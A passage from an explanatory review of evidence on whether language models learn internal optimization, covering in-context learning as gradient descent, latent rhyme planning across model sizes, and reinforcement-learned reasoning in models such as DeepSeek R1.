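These networks were small and saw only artificial data. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that such experiments show that transformer weights can implement gradient descent, but give no reason to think that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The networks in the 2022 paper were trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test. The 2023 experiments partly answer this objection because they trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, but the sequences came from a few simple families of rules.

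Shen and colleagues also compared the 2022 construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. At that size, over 99.99 per cent of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMA has far fewer near-zero weights. This difference doesn't settle whether LLaMA makes the same calculation, because the calculation depends only on certain products of the matrices. A network that represented its inputs in rotated coordinates could make it with hardly any zeros.

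Their argument from the order of examples is harder to answer. Gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, are very sensitive to order. A left-to-right transformer that took several steps of gradient descent would also be somewhat sensitive to order if its examples were noisy, because the early examples miss corrections from later ones. But Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA was considerably more sensitive to order than even common variants of gradient descent that can depend on it.

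Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA up to eight labelled examples in its input, and compared the results with fine-tuning (further training) on the same examples. Examples in the input usually led to higher accuracy, and the two methods made different words probable. On a set of news articles, fine-tuning gave 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent. They suggest that a language model may use the examples to recognise a task it already knows.

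The comparison is only indirect, because the researchers fine-tuned either the whole model or the value weights of one layer, while the hypothesis concerns a much smaller model inside the network's activity. They acknowledge that they couldn't check every candidate for this smaller model. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning isn't the same as fine-tuning, but don't establish whether some part of a language model fits a small model to its input on some tasks.

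The objection that these studies rely on simplified attention has become weaker. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which compares examples through a similarity function instead of a plain dot product. But this still needs testing in models trained on ordinary text.

### Memorised tasks or a general procedure

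Even on artificial tasks, training doesn't always produce a general procedure. Suppose the training tasks used only two rules, "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 2.5". A network could memorise both and use the examples only to tell which one applies. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), it would settle on 2.5, which fits better, and predict 7.5 for an input of 3. It would be very accurate in training but unable to learn doubling.

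In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues varied the number of regression tasks used to train a transformer. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved as though no other tasks existed. When trained on enough tasks, it could solve new ones. A smaller transformer needed about 2<sup>11.5</sup> (2,900) tasks to do this, and the results were similar after 500,000 and 2 million training steps. This fits the 2019 toy model's prediction about varied tasks.

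Longer training can have the opposite effect. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters, followed by another drawing of one of them. A character's label never changed during training, so the network could either read the label from the input or recall it from memory. To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels. At first the network mostly gave the swapped label, so it was reading the input. Over about 20 million training sequences, it switched to the label it had memorised, although it could use its memory only when that label appeared somewhere in the input.

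The two strategies compete, but they also share the network's second layer, which copies a label from the input to the output. The memory strategy develops slowly and helps form this layer, which the reading strategy can use before the memory strategy is complete. When Singh and colleagues made the third character an exact copy of one of the first two, the network kept reading labels from its input. Reading a label is a form of copying, so the experiment shows that in-context learning can disappear, but it doesn't show that an optimizer can disappear.

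Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two effects in regression, classification and a game of drawing balls from urns. They compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor uses only the tasks that appeared in training, and the generalising predictor uses every task the same source could have produced. Training on more tasks made the networks behave more like the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, training for longer made them behave more like the memorising one again.

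They explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Training acts like a gradual weighing of evidence, in which the simpler predictor starts out more probable and the memorising one becomes relatively more probable over time.

Suppose that memorising 1,000 tasks takes 9,000 more bits than the general procedure but saves 0.01 bits on each training sequence. Memorising then takes fewer bits in total only after 900,000 sequences. With 2,000 tasks, memorising might take 18,000 extra bits and save only 0.006 bits per sequence, because a longer list rules out fewer possibilities, so the crossover would come after 3 million sequences. With only a handful of tasks, memorising needs so few extra bits that the crossover comes almost at once.

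Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has three fitted parameters and assumes that error falls as a power law in the amount of data. It predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights. It also correctly implied that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. This may be why Raventós and colleagues saw so little change when they trained for four times as long.

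This is some of the best evidence for the argument from simplicity, since a preference for simple solutions explains why networks learn a general procedure even though it fits their training data less well. But Wurgaft and colleagues assume this preference and show that it accounts for the networks' behaviour. They don't measure the length of any algorithm inside the networks. A general procedure also need not be an optimizer. In the urn game, the generalising predictor counts how often each colour has come up and adds one to every count, so that unseen colours remain possible, but it doesn't search for anything.

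There is less evidence about model size. In the 2023 experiments, a three-layer transformer matched three steps of the procedure much as the seven-layer one matched seven. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier work by Akyürek and others found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like the exact best-fit formula. Von Oswald and colleagues thought that larger models still used gradient descent on transformed inputs. It is hard to tell from a network's outputs which account is right, since enough well-chosen steps lead to the exact solution. A larger network also has more room to memorise tasks, so it might need to train on more of them before it learns a general procedure.

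### What kind of optimizer this is

Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, so a transformer that takes several steps of it arguably counts as an internal optimizer. The 2023 paper presents its networks as a toy model of mesa-optimization, but they do less well on the four tests. More computation helps, because each additional step reduces the error. But the network doesn't represent the outcomes of possible actions, and it follows a single path towards a better fit instead of comparing candidates. The memorizing predictor comes closer to comparing alternatives, since it checks every stored task against the examples.

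It is less clear whether an objective determines the output. The errors on the individual examples determine every step, but the network doesn't have to calculate the total error, and the choice of squared error is built into its weights. A single step from zero hardly counts as optimization, because the network applies a fixed formula once. The case is stronger for deeper networks, which correct the results of earlier steps.

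This optimizer need not have any goal concerning the outside world. It minimises a prediction error over the numbers in its input, and it discards the small model it has fitted to them when the input ends. It has no more reason to influence anything outside the calculation than a program that fits a line to points on a graph.

A learned optimization procedure can still have the wrong objective for a new task. The 2023 paper tested the next-item transformers on ordinary regression problems, in which inputs and answers alternate. Their predictions improved as they read more examples, but they still paired every item with the next one. Given the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, they would correctly pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, but would also pair the first answer with the second input. Fitting each item to the next was the right objective in training but slightly wrong for this task. Tuning a separator token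 placed between examples improved the predictions considerably. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this kind of mismatch, but here it only makes the predictions less accurate.

### Building the optimizer in

Designers can build a fitting procedure into a transformer so that it doesn't have to learn one. The 2023 paper introduced the mesa-layer, an attention layer that calculates the best fit directly. On the artificial sequences, a two-layer network with one mesa-layer did better than all the other networks in the paper, including the seven-layer transformers. But the mesa-layer had to process its input one item at a time, which made training slow.

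In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation and trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters. At every token, each attention head fits a linear model to the text so far using the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve such problems in steps. Some heads need many more steps than others, and more as the text gets longer. A model that stopped each calculation once it was accurate enough did as well as one that always took 30 steps, but needed about nine on average.

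Several related designs also fit a model to their input. DeltaNet takes one step of gradient descent per token, Titans adds momentum to the steps, and Atlas fits only a recent stretch of text but can use a non-linear model. These designs are commercially attractive because they keep a summary of fixed size, whereas a standard transformer needs more memory and computation for each new token as the text gets longer.

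MesaNet partly follows the 2019 suggestion to write the search by hand, in this case a procedure for fitting. Programmers wrote that procedure, but training determines the keys and values, and therefore what each head fits to what. MesaNet thus contains many small optimizers whose objectives nobody specified, though all of those objectives concern how well one set of numbers predicts another.

MesaNet's results also suggest what fitting can contribute to language modelling. At 1 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well on average as a standard transformer. It scored 10.1 per cent on unscrambling words after 100 examples, compared with the transformer's 7.0. But on questions that required recalling information from the input, it scored 41.8 per cent, compared with the transformer's 52.3. The transformer can look back at every earlier token, while MesaNet has only its summary of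 them. Language models therefore probably get much of their benefit from context by retrieving particular details, which fitting a small model to the input doesn't explain.

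## Language models of increasing size that plan words ahead

Researchers have found cases of latent planning in language models, even though writing one token at a time doesn't require a model to plan how a sentence will end. In latent planning, a model's internal activity represents a word it hasn't reached yet, and this representation affects both that word and the text leading up to it. Researchers often test for this with rhyme, because a rhyming couplet limits the last word of a line without fixing the words before it.

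### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to write word by word until the end of the line and only then pick a word that rhymed and made sense.

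The full study, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, found the opposite. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed these features and let the model write the line again.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "habit", and the words before it changed to suit. Injecting a feature for "green" made the model write a sensible line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In tests, steering these features changed the final word only when it was done at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", by activating features for comparisons. In a sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, a line about gentle moonlight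 was followed by "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence of a plan, because changing one representation altered both the ending and the words leading up to it. But the detailed analysis covers only a few examples, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, because the model is closed. A study of one model also can't show whether planning depends on size.

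### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for latent planning in five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Their definition has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for that word or concept. For example, a model plans forward if it has a representation of "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" and this later causes it to write "Austin". It also plans backward only if the representation causes it to write "is" first, which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

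In one of their tests, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model can reliably write "an" rather than "a" only if it already represents the noun. Of the test's 458 descriptions, 353 need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time without planning. The informative cases are therefore the ones that need "an". Another test uses arithmetic, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because only one dog remains.

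| Qwen-3 size | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Features for the planned word in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | fails | few |
| 4 billion | sometimes | just below chance | many when it is right, few when it is wrong |
| 8 billion | more often | always | many when it is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | over 80% | always | many in both cases |

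The small models could do the sums, so their failures had another cause. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism using transcoders, additional networks that translate part of a model's activity into features people can label. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely in cases the models had answered correctly. When the models had answered wrongly, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models write by default.

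This meets both parts of the definition, though the plan reaches only two tokens ahead. A model might be treating "an accountant" as a single long word rather than planning, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

The ability also varies between tasks. When models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", none wrote "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and few had features for the planned noun. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it. Swapping the planned noun produced the expected measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in larger models, though the test had only ten sentences.

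### Do smaller models plan a whole line?

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

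To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each new line and had the model supply it again. If the model had written towards the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more often from the new words than from the original ones. But while the researchers kept pushing it towards the new rhyme, it reached that rhyme about equally often from either set of words. When they stopped, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, even from the new words.

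Hanna and Ameisen's account of the mechanism explains this result. The model begins the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then cause attention heads to retrieve from the first line the sound that the last word must match. Larger models occasionally plan a short phrase, such as "in the night". But when the researchers activated features for words like "night" in simple stories, even the largest model wrote a coherent phrase adapted to the word only about 10 per cent of the time.

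In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated a model's average activity for first lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme normally would.

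This result could occur without planning. If the intervention makes the model process "brick" as a word ending in "-ain", the model could write most of the next line without regard to rhyme and use the altered sound only to choose the last word. To test whether the rhyme also affected the earlier words, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model complete what was left. For example, "light" is a likely ending for "Soaring above bathed in a golden" even without a rhyme to match. In all 23 models, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

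Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present even in models with only 1 billion parameters. This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's result for couplets, but the tests measure different things. A model would pass Maar and colleagues' test even if it prepared for the rhyme only in the last two or three words before it. Hanna and Ameisen's test could also miss weak backward planning, because their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. Small models probably prepare for a rhyme over the last few words but seldom build a whole line around it.

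Results on the choice between "a" and "an" conflict in a similar way. Maar and colleagues changed the model's activity at the end of a question so that it would give a different answer, such as "whale" instead of "elephant". In all 23 models, this also made the model more likely to write "a" instead of "an". But in Hanna and Ameisen's test, the small Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". The two tests differed, however. Maar and colleagues measured whether strengthening a plan shifts the choice of article, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chooses correctly without help. Maar and colleagues also chose questions that were easy for small models, and gave the models an example of each article first.

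In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had planned "habit", and suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the earlier words. They suggest that it improvised, using nearby sounds and the theme to find a rhyme late in the line. This single example doesn't refute an average over many couplets, but it suggests that a model can write a good rhyme without planning it.

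### Information a model has but doesn't use

Some researchers say a model is planning if a probe can predict something about its future output. For example, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activity of models that had read a prompt but not yet begun to answer. The probes could predict properties of the whole response, such as its length.

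Hanna and Ameisen think this is too generous. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model would have no need to plan. They repeated an experiment in which a model continues a story by introducing an animal. In one model, Llama-3 8B, a probe predicted the animal fairly well from the activity at the last token of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the replacement produced the second animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The words before the animal also suggested little planning, since "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or almost any other animal. The experiment could have missed a plan stored partly at earlier tokens, but it shows that the information the probe used was not enough to determine the animal.

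In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model uses, in three families of models. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity at the line break. These probes did better than probes applied one token later, and the advantage grew with model size in every family. In Google's Gemma-3 models, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The result did not extend to ordinary text, where probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

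They then tested whether the models use the information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activity at one token from one version to the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activity in all layers.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
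|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on the information at the line break. In the other models, attention heads may copy the sound of the last word to the line break, where a probe can read it. But when these models later produce a rhyme, they use the last word itself instead of the copy.

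Around layer 30 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B, the main influence on the rhyme shifts from the last word of the line to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme switched in 57 per cent of cases. Replacing all the activity at the line break in the most effective layer switched it in 63 per cent.

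Their experiment used only five pairs of lines. It checked only whether the final rhyme changed, so it tested forward planning but not whether the model prepares for the rhyme. The results of Maar and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores the line break might still plan by using the last word.

### Is a planned word the result of a search?

Latent planning passes the first of the four tests for an internal optimizer, at least in a limited sense. The model represents a future word, but that word is part of its own output, whereas a chess network that represents its opponent's reply has to predict what something else will do.

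The evidence that models compare alternatives is weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and suppressing one led it to use the other. But the model could do the same with a memorised list of words that rhyme with "grab it" if it always used the most strongly activated one. The experiment doesn't show that the model evaluated how good a line each word would allow.

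*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2025) comes closer to testing this. It measured how much information about possible continuations a model holds before it writes its answer. On path-finding problems with more than one correct answer, the models held more information about correct paths they didn't choose than about unrelated decoys. For a model trained to predict the next token, the ratio was 7.6 to 1 on short problems but only 1.45 to 1 on long ones, where accuracy fell from 92 to 60 per cent. This shows that a model can keep track of more than one good option, but not that it scores them against each other, because a model that marked every reachable route and followed one at random would also hold this information.

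How far ahead the models planned also depended on the task. Information about future tokens faded quickly with distance when the models produced text from an artificial grammar, but it stayed high for later steps in path-finding. A model that plans only a short way ahead in a couplet may therefore still be able to plan further on a task that requires it.

It is also doubtful that an objective determines which word the model plans. Changing the rhyming sound often leads a model to a different word, so the target sound is at least partly separate from the words that match it. But injecting "green" as the planned word made Claude 3.5 Haiku write a line that didn't rhyme. A model that checked whether its planned word rhymed should have rejected "green", unless the injection overwhelmed the check. The model seems to retrieve a suitable word and then write towards it. In Demski's terms, writing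 towards the word is control rather than selection.

None of these experiments applied the fourth test, which gives the same model more or less computation before it chooses a word. Larger models do more computation, but they also know more words and can store more heuristics, so comparing models of different sizes can't replace this test. The evidence shows that language models sometimes choose a word in advance, but not that they choose it by search.

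### What the trend with size supports

Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models are better at planning a word ahead and fitting a short phrase to it. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in larger models. These results are some evidence against the idea that larger networks plan less because they have room for more heuristics. They support the argument that greater capacity lets a network learn internal procedures that smaller ones can't. However, these procedures fall short of the search that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

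Size alone doesn't explain the differences between families. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, despite being more than twice as large. Qwen3-32B doesn't either, although it nearly matches Gemma-3-27B in number of layers and layer width. Maar and colleagues also steered rhymes at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which is much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen3-32B.

The families differ in training data, architecture and how they divide text into tokens. Gemma models treat a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them. This difference in tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them but don't use the line break. All the comparisons between sizes used models that companies had already trained for other purposes. A cleaner experiment would be to train models of several sizes on the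 same text with the same design, then test each for both forward and backward planning.

The planning mechanisms also seem to be specialised. Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets, but the heads that carry rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think models learn to plan one kind of task at a time. According to the argument from simplicity, a model should learn a short general procedure that it can reuse everywhere, but these results look more like a collection of separate skills.

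Imitating human text is enough to produce some latent planning, since models trained only to predict text did slightly better on the "an" test than versions with further training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, however, that this kind of training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized slightly for that token, but it then continues from the correct "an" in the text. They expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on models to plan, because there a model writes its own text and has to continue from its mistakes.

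## Reasoning models that search in written text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. In its chain of thought, a model can try an approach, find a mistake and try something else, which looks a lot like search.

R1 is a useful example because DeepSeek described its training in detail. The company also trained a version called R1-Zero by reward alone, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

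### Reward without demonstrations

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from its base model V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The company skipped the usual training on worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. It used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format, and no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

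The model attempted each question 16 times. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training scored each attempt against the rest of its group by the formula

A = (r − m)/s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that each correct answer earns one point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces the whole text of a successful attempt, including any false starts and corrections. A habit of checking will therefore spread if attempts that include checks succeed more often.

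R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also became much longer, although the training did not reward length directly.

DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training as at the start. In one example, the model stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has reached an "aha moment" and goes back over its steps. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, which may explain part of this change. The word counts are also weak evidence of search, because longer answers contain more of most words, and a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

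DeepSeek had less success when it hand-programmed a tree search like AlphaZero's, using a second model to estimate the value of partial answers. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the company found it hard to train a value model good enough to keep improving the system.

R1-Zero isn't a pure case of learning from reward, because its base model, V3, had already learned to imitate a huge amount of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The company therefore ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, the model clearly outperformed GPT-4o on competition mathematics. This suggests that a model can learn long reasoning without training on another reasoning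 model's output, although Qwen2-Math had still been trained on plenty of human mathematics.

### Starting from imitation

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first had V3 imitate a few thousand of R1-Zero's successful attempts, which human annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational style. DeepSeek then improved this model with reinforcement learning and collected about 800,000 new examples, three quarters of which were the improved model's reasoning. A fresh copy of V3 was trained to imitate these examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

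| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reward only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1444 |
| R1, stage 1 | imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1534 |
| R1, stage 2 | reward | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1687 |
| R1, stage 3 | imitation of 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1746 |
| R1, finished | reward | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2029 |

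Imitation worked well once the examples existed. Training V3 on a few thousand of them raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent, about 70 per cent of the gain that R1-Zero made through reward. With 800,000 examples, imitation matched R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the 800,000 examples. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reward instead, for over 10,000 steps, but a copy of the same model that imitated R1's reasoning did better on every benchmark. In earlier experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME when trained by reward, and they began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that learning to reason from reward requires a large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B did improve with reward, so a model's earlier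 training must matter as well as its size.

Human solutions are less useful for this kind of imitation because, as DeepSeek points out, they often leave out the reflection and checking that R1-Zero's text includes. Like the chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained on written search trees, the smaller models therefore learned from the steps of a search as well as its results. Programmers supplied the search in chess, while reinforcement learning had produced the search that the smaller models imitated.

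### Why some models gain more from reward

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what a model needs to have learned before reward can improve its reasoning. They used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, started with similarly low scores and then received identical reinforcement learning. Qwen's score rose to about 60 per cent, while Llama's reached only 30.

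Even before this training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama seldom did either. Gandhi and colleagues also looked for two other habits, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples showing chosen habits, and trained Llama to imitate these before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

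The examples worked equally well when all of their final answers were wrong. When the researchers used examples of placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. The improvement therefore came from the habits, and neither correct answers nor extra length could replace them. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

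Increasing model size didn't reliably produce these habits. Llama-3.1-70B generally showed more of them than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but it still rarely backtracked. The small Llama reached Qwen's level after further pre-training on mathematical web pages selected for containing more of these habits.

This experiment is one of the most direct tests of the argument from imitation, because the researchers changed what a model imitated and kept the reward the same. It suggests that imitating text that contains search makes it easier for reward to produce more search. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model may need some of these search habits beforehand, since reward can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. That can't be true of all learned search, because the Sokoban agent began with no such habits. But that agent had a long training run and earned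 rewards for partial progress, whereas Llama had only 250 training steps.

### New abilities or better selection

If reward only strengthens abilities a model already has, it may make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods work this way. They use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

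Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

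Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, using models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

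The base models' success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can apparently give a student model methods that it lacked but its teacher had.

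Miłosz and colleagues saw something similar in chess, where reward mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked second or third. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 128 to 1 in 2 amounts to six bits of optimization. Training has done some of the selection that would otherwise require sampling many answers and picking a good one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title, which continues "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum controls the order of training problems, usually from easier to harder. This might help when the full problem is too hard to learn from directly. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts, so reward on the full problem will teach it nothing. But it will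 solve a two-step version about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on shorter versions raises its reliability to 90 per cent per step, it will solve the full problem about 35 per cent of the time.

The base model could already perform every step in this example, but in practice it could not produce the complete solution. Adding abilities is therefore much harder to distinguish from selecting existing ones in long tasks than in short ones. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomically large number of attempts would eventually produce any solution, and they leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities. They also suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities. Developers increasingly train commercial agents on such multi-turn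 tasks.

### How much comes from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers at a given length and also lets it use longer chains of thought. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who studies AI governance, argues that most of the gain comes from the longer reasoning. In one comparison between a base model and a reasoning model, reinforcement learning improved results modestly at a fixed length, and reasoning for about 30 times as long improved them much more.

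Ord also compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation for each answer raised the model's AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. On this estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as reasoning three times as long. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes, so Ord had to infer the scale from their markings, but later comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 fit the estimate.

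These models clearly pass the test of doing better with more computation when they run. But this alone doesn't show that they search, since writing out the steps also helps with long multiplication, which doesn't require comparing alternatives. The placeholder experiment in Countdown is more informative, because extra text helped only if the model had learned to check and backtrack.

The gains from training and from longer reasoning are also hard to separate. Longer reasoning produces most of the improvement, but the model can't use it well until training has taught it how.

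### Whether the search is internal

A chain of thought lets a transformer take more steps than the fixed number in a single forward pass, because each new token starts another pass that can use everything written so far. The text serves as memory, so the model can record a failed attempt before making the next one.

This also gives search a shorter description, since the model can store "try something, check it, go back" once instead of once for every repetition. The argument from simplicity therefore applies better to reasoning models than to models that search within a single pass, although none of these experiments varied the pressure towards simplicity.

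In Countdown, a model that reasons in this way comes close to passing all four tests. It writes out the results of combining numbers, tries several combinations, compares the results with the target and benefits from more steps. The target is part of the prompt, so an experimenter can easily change it from 32 to another number and see whether the model pursues the new target equally well.

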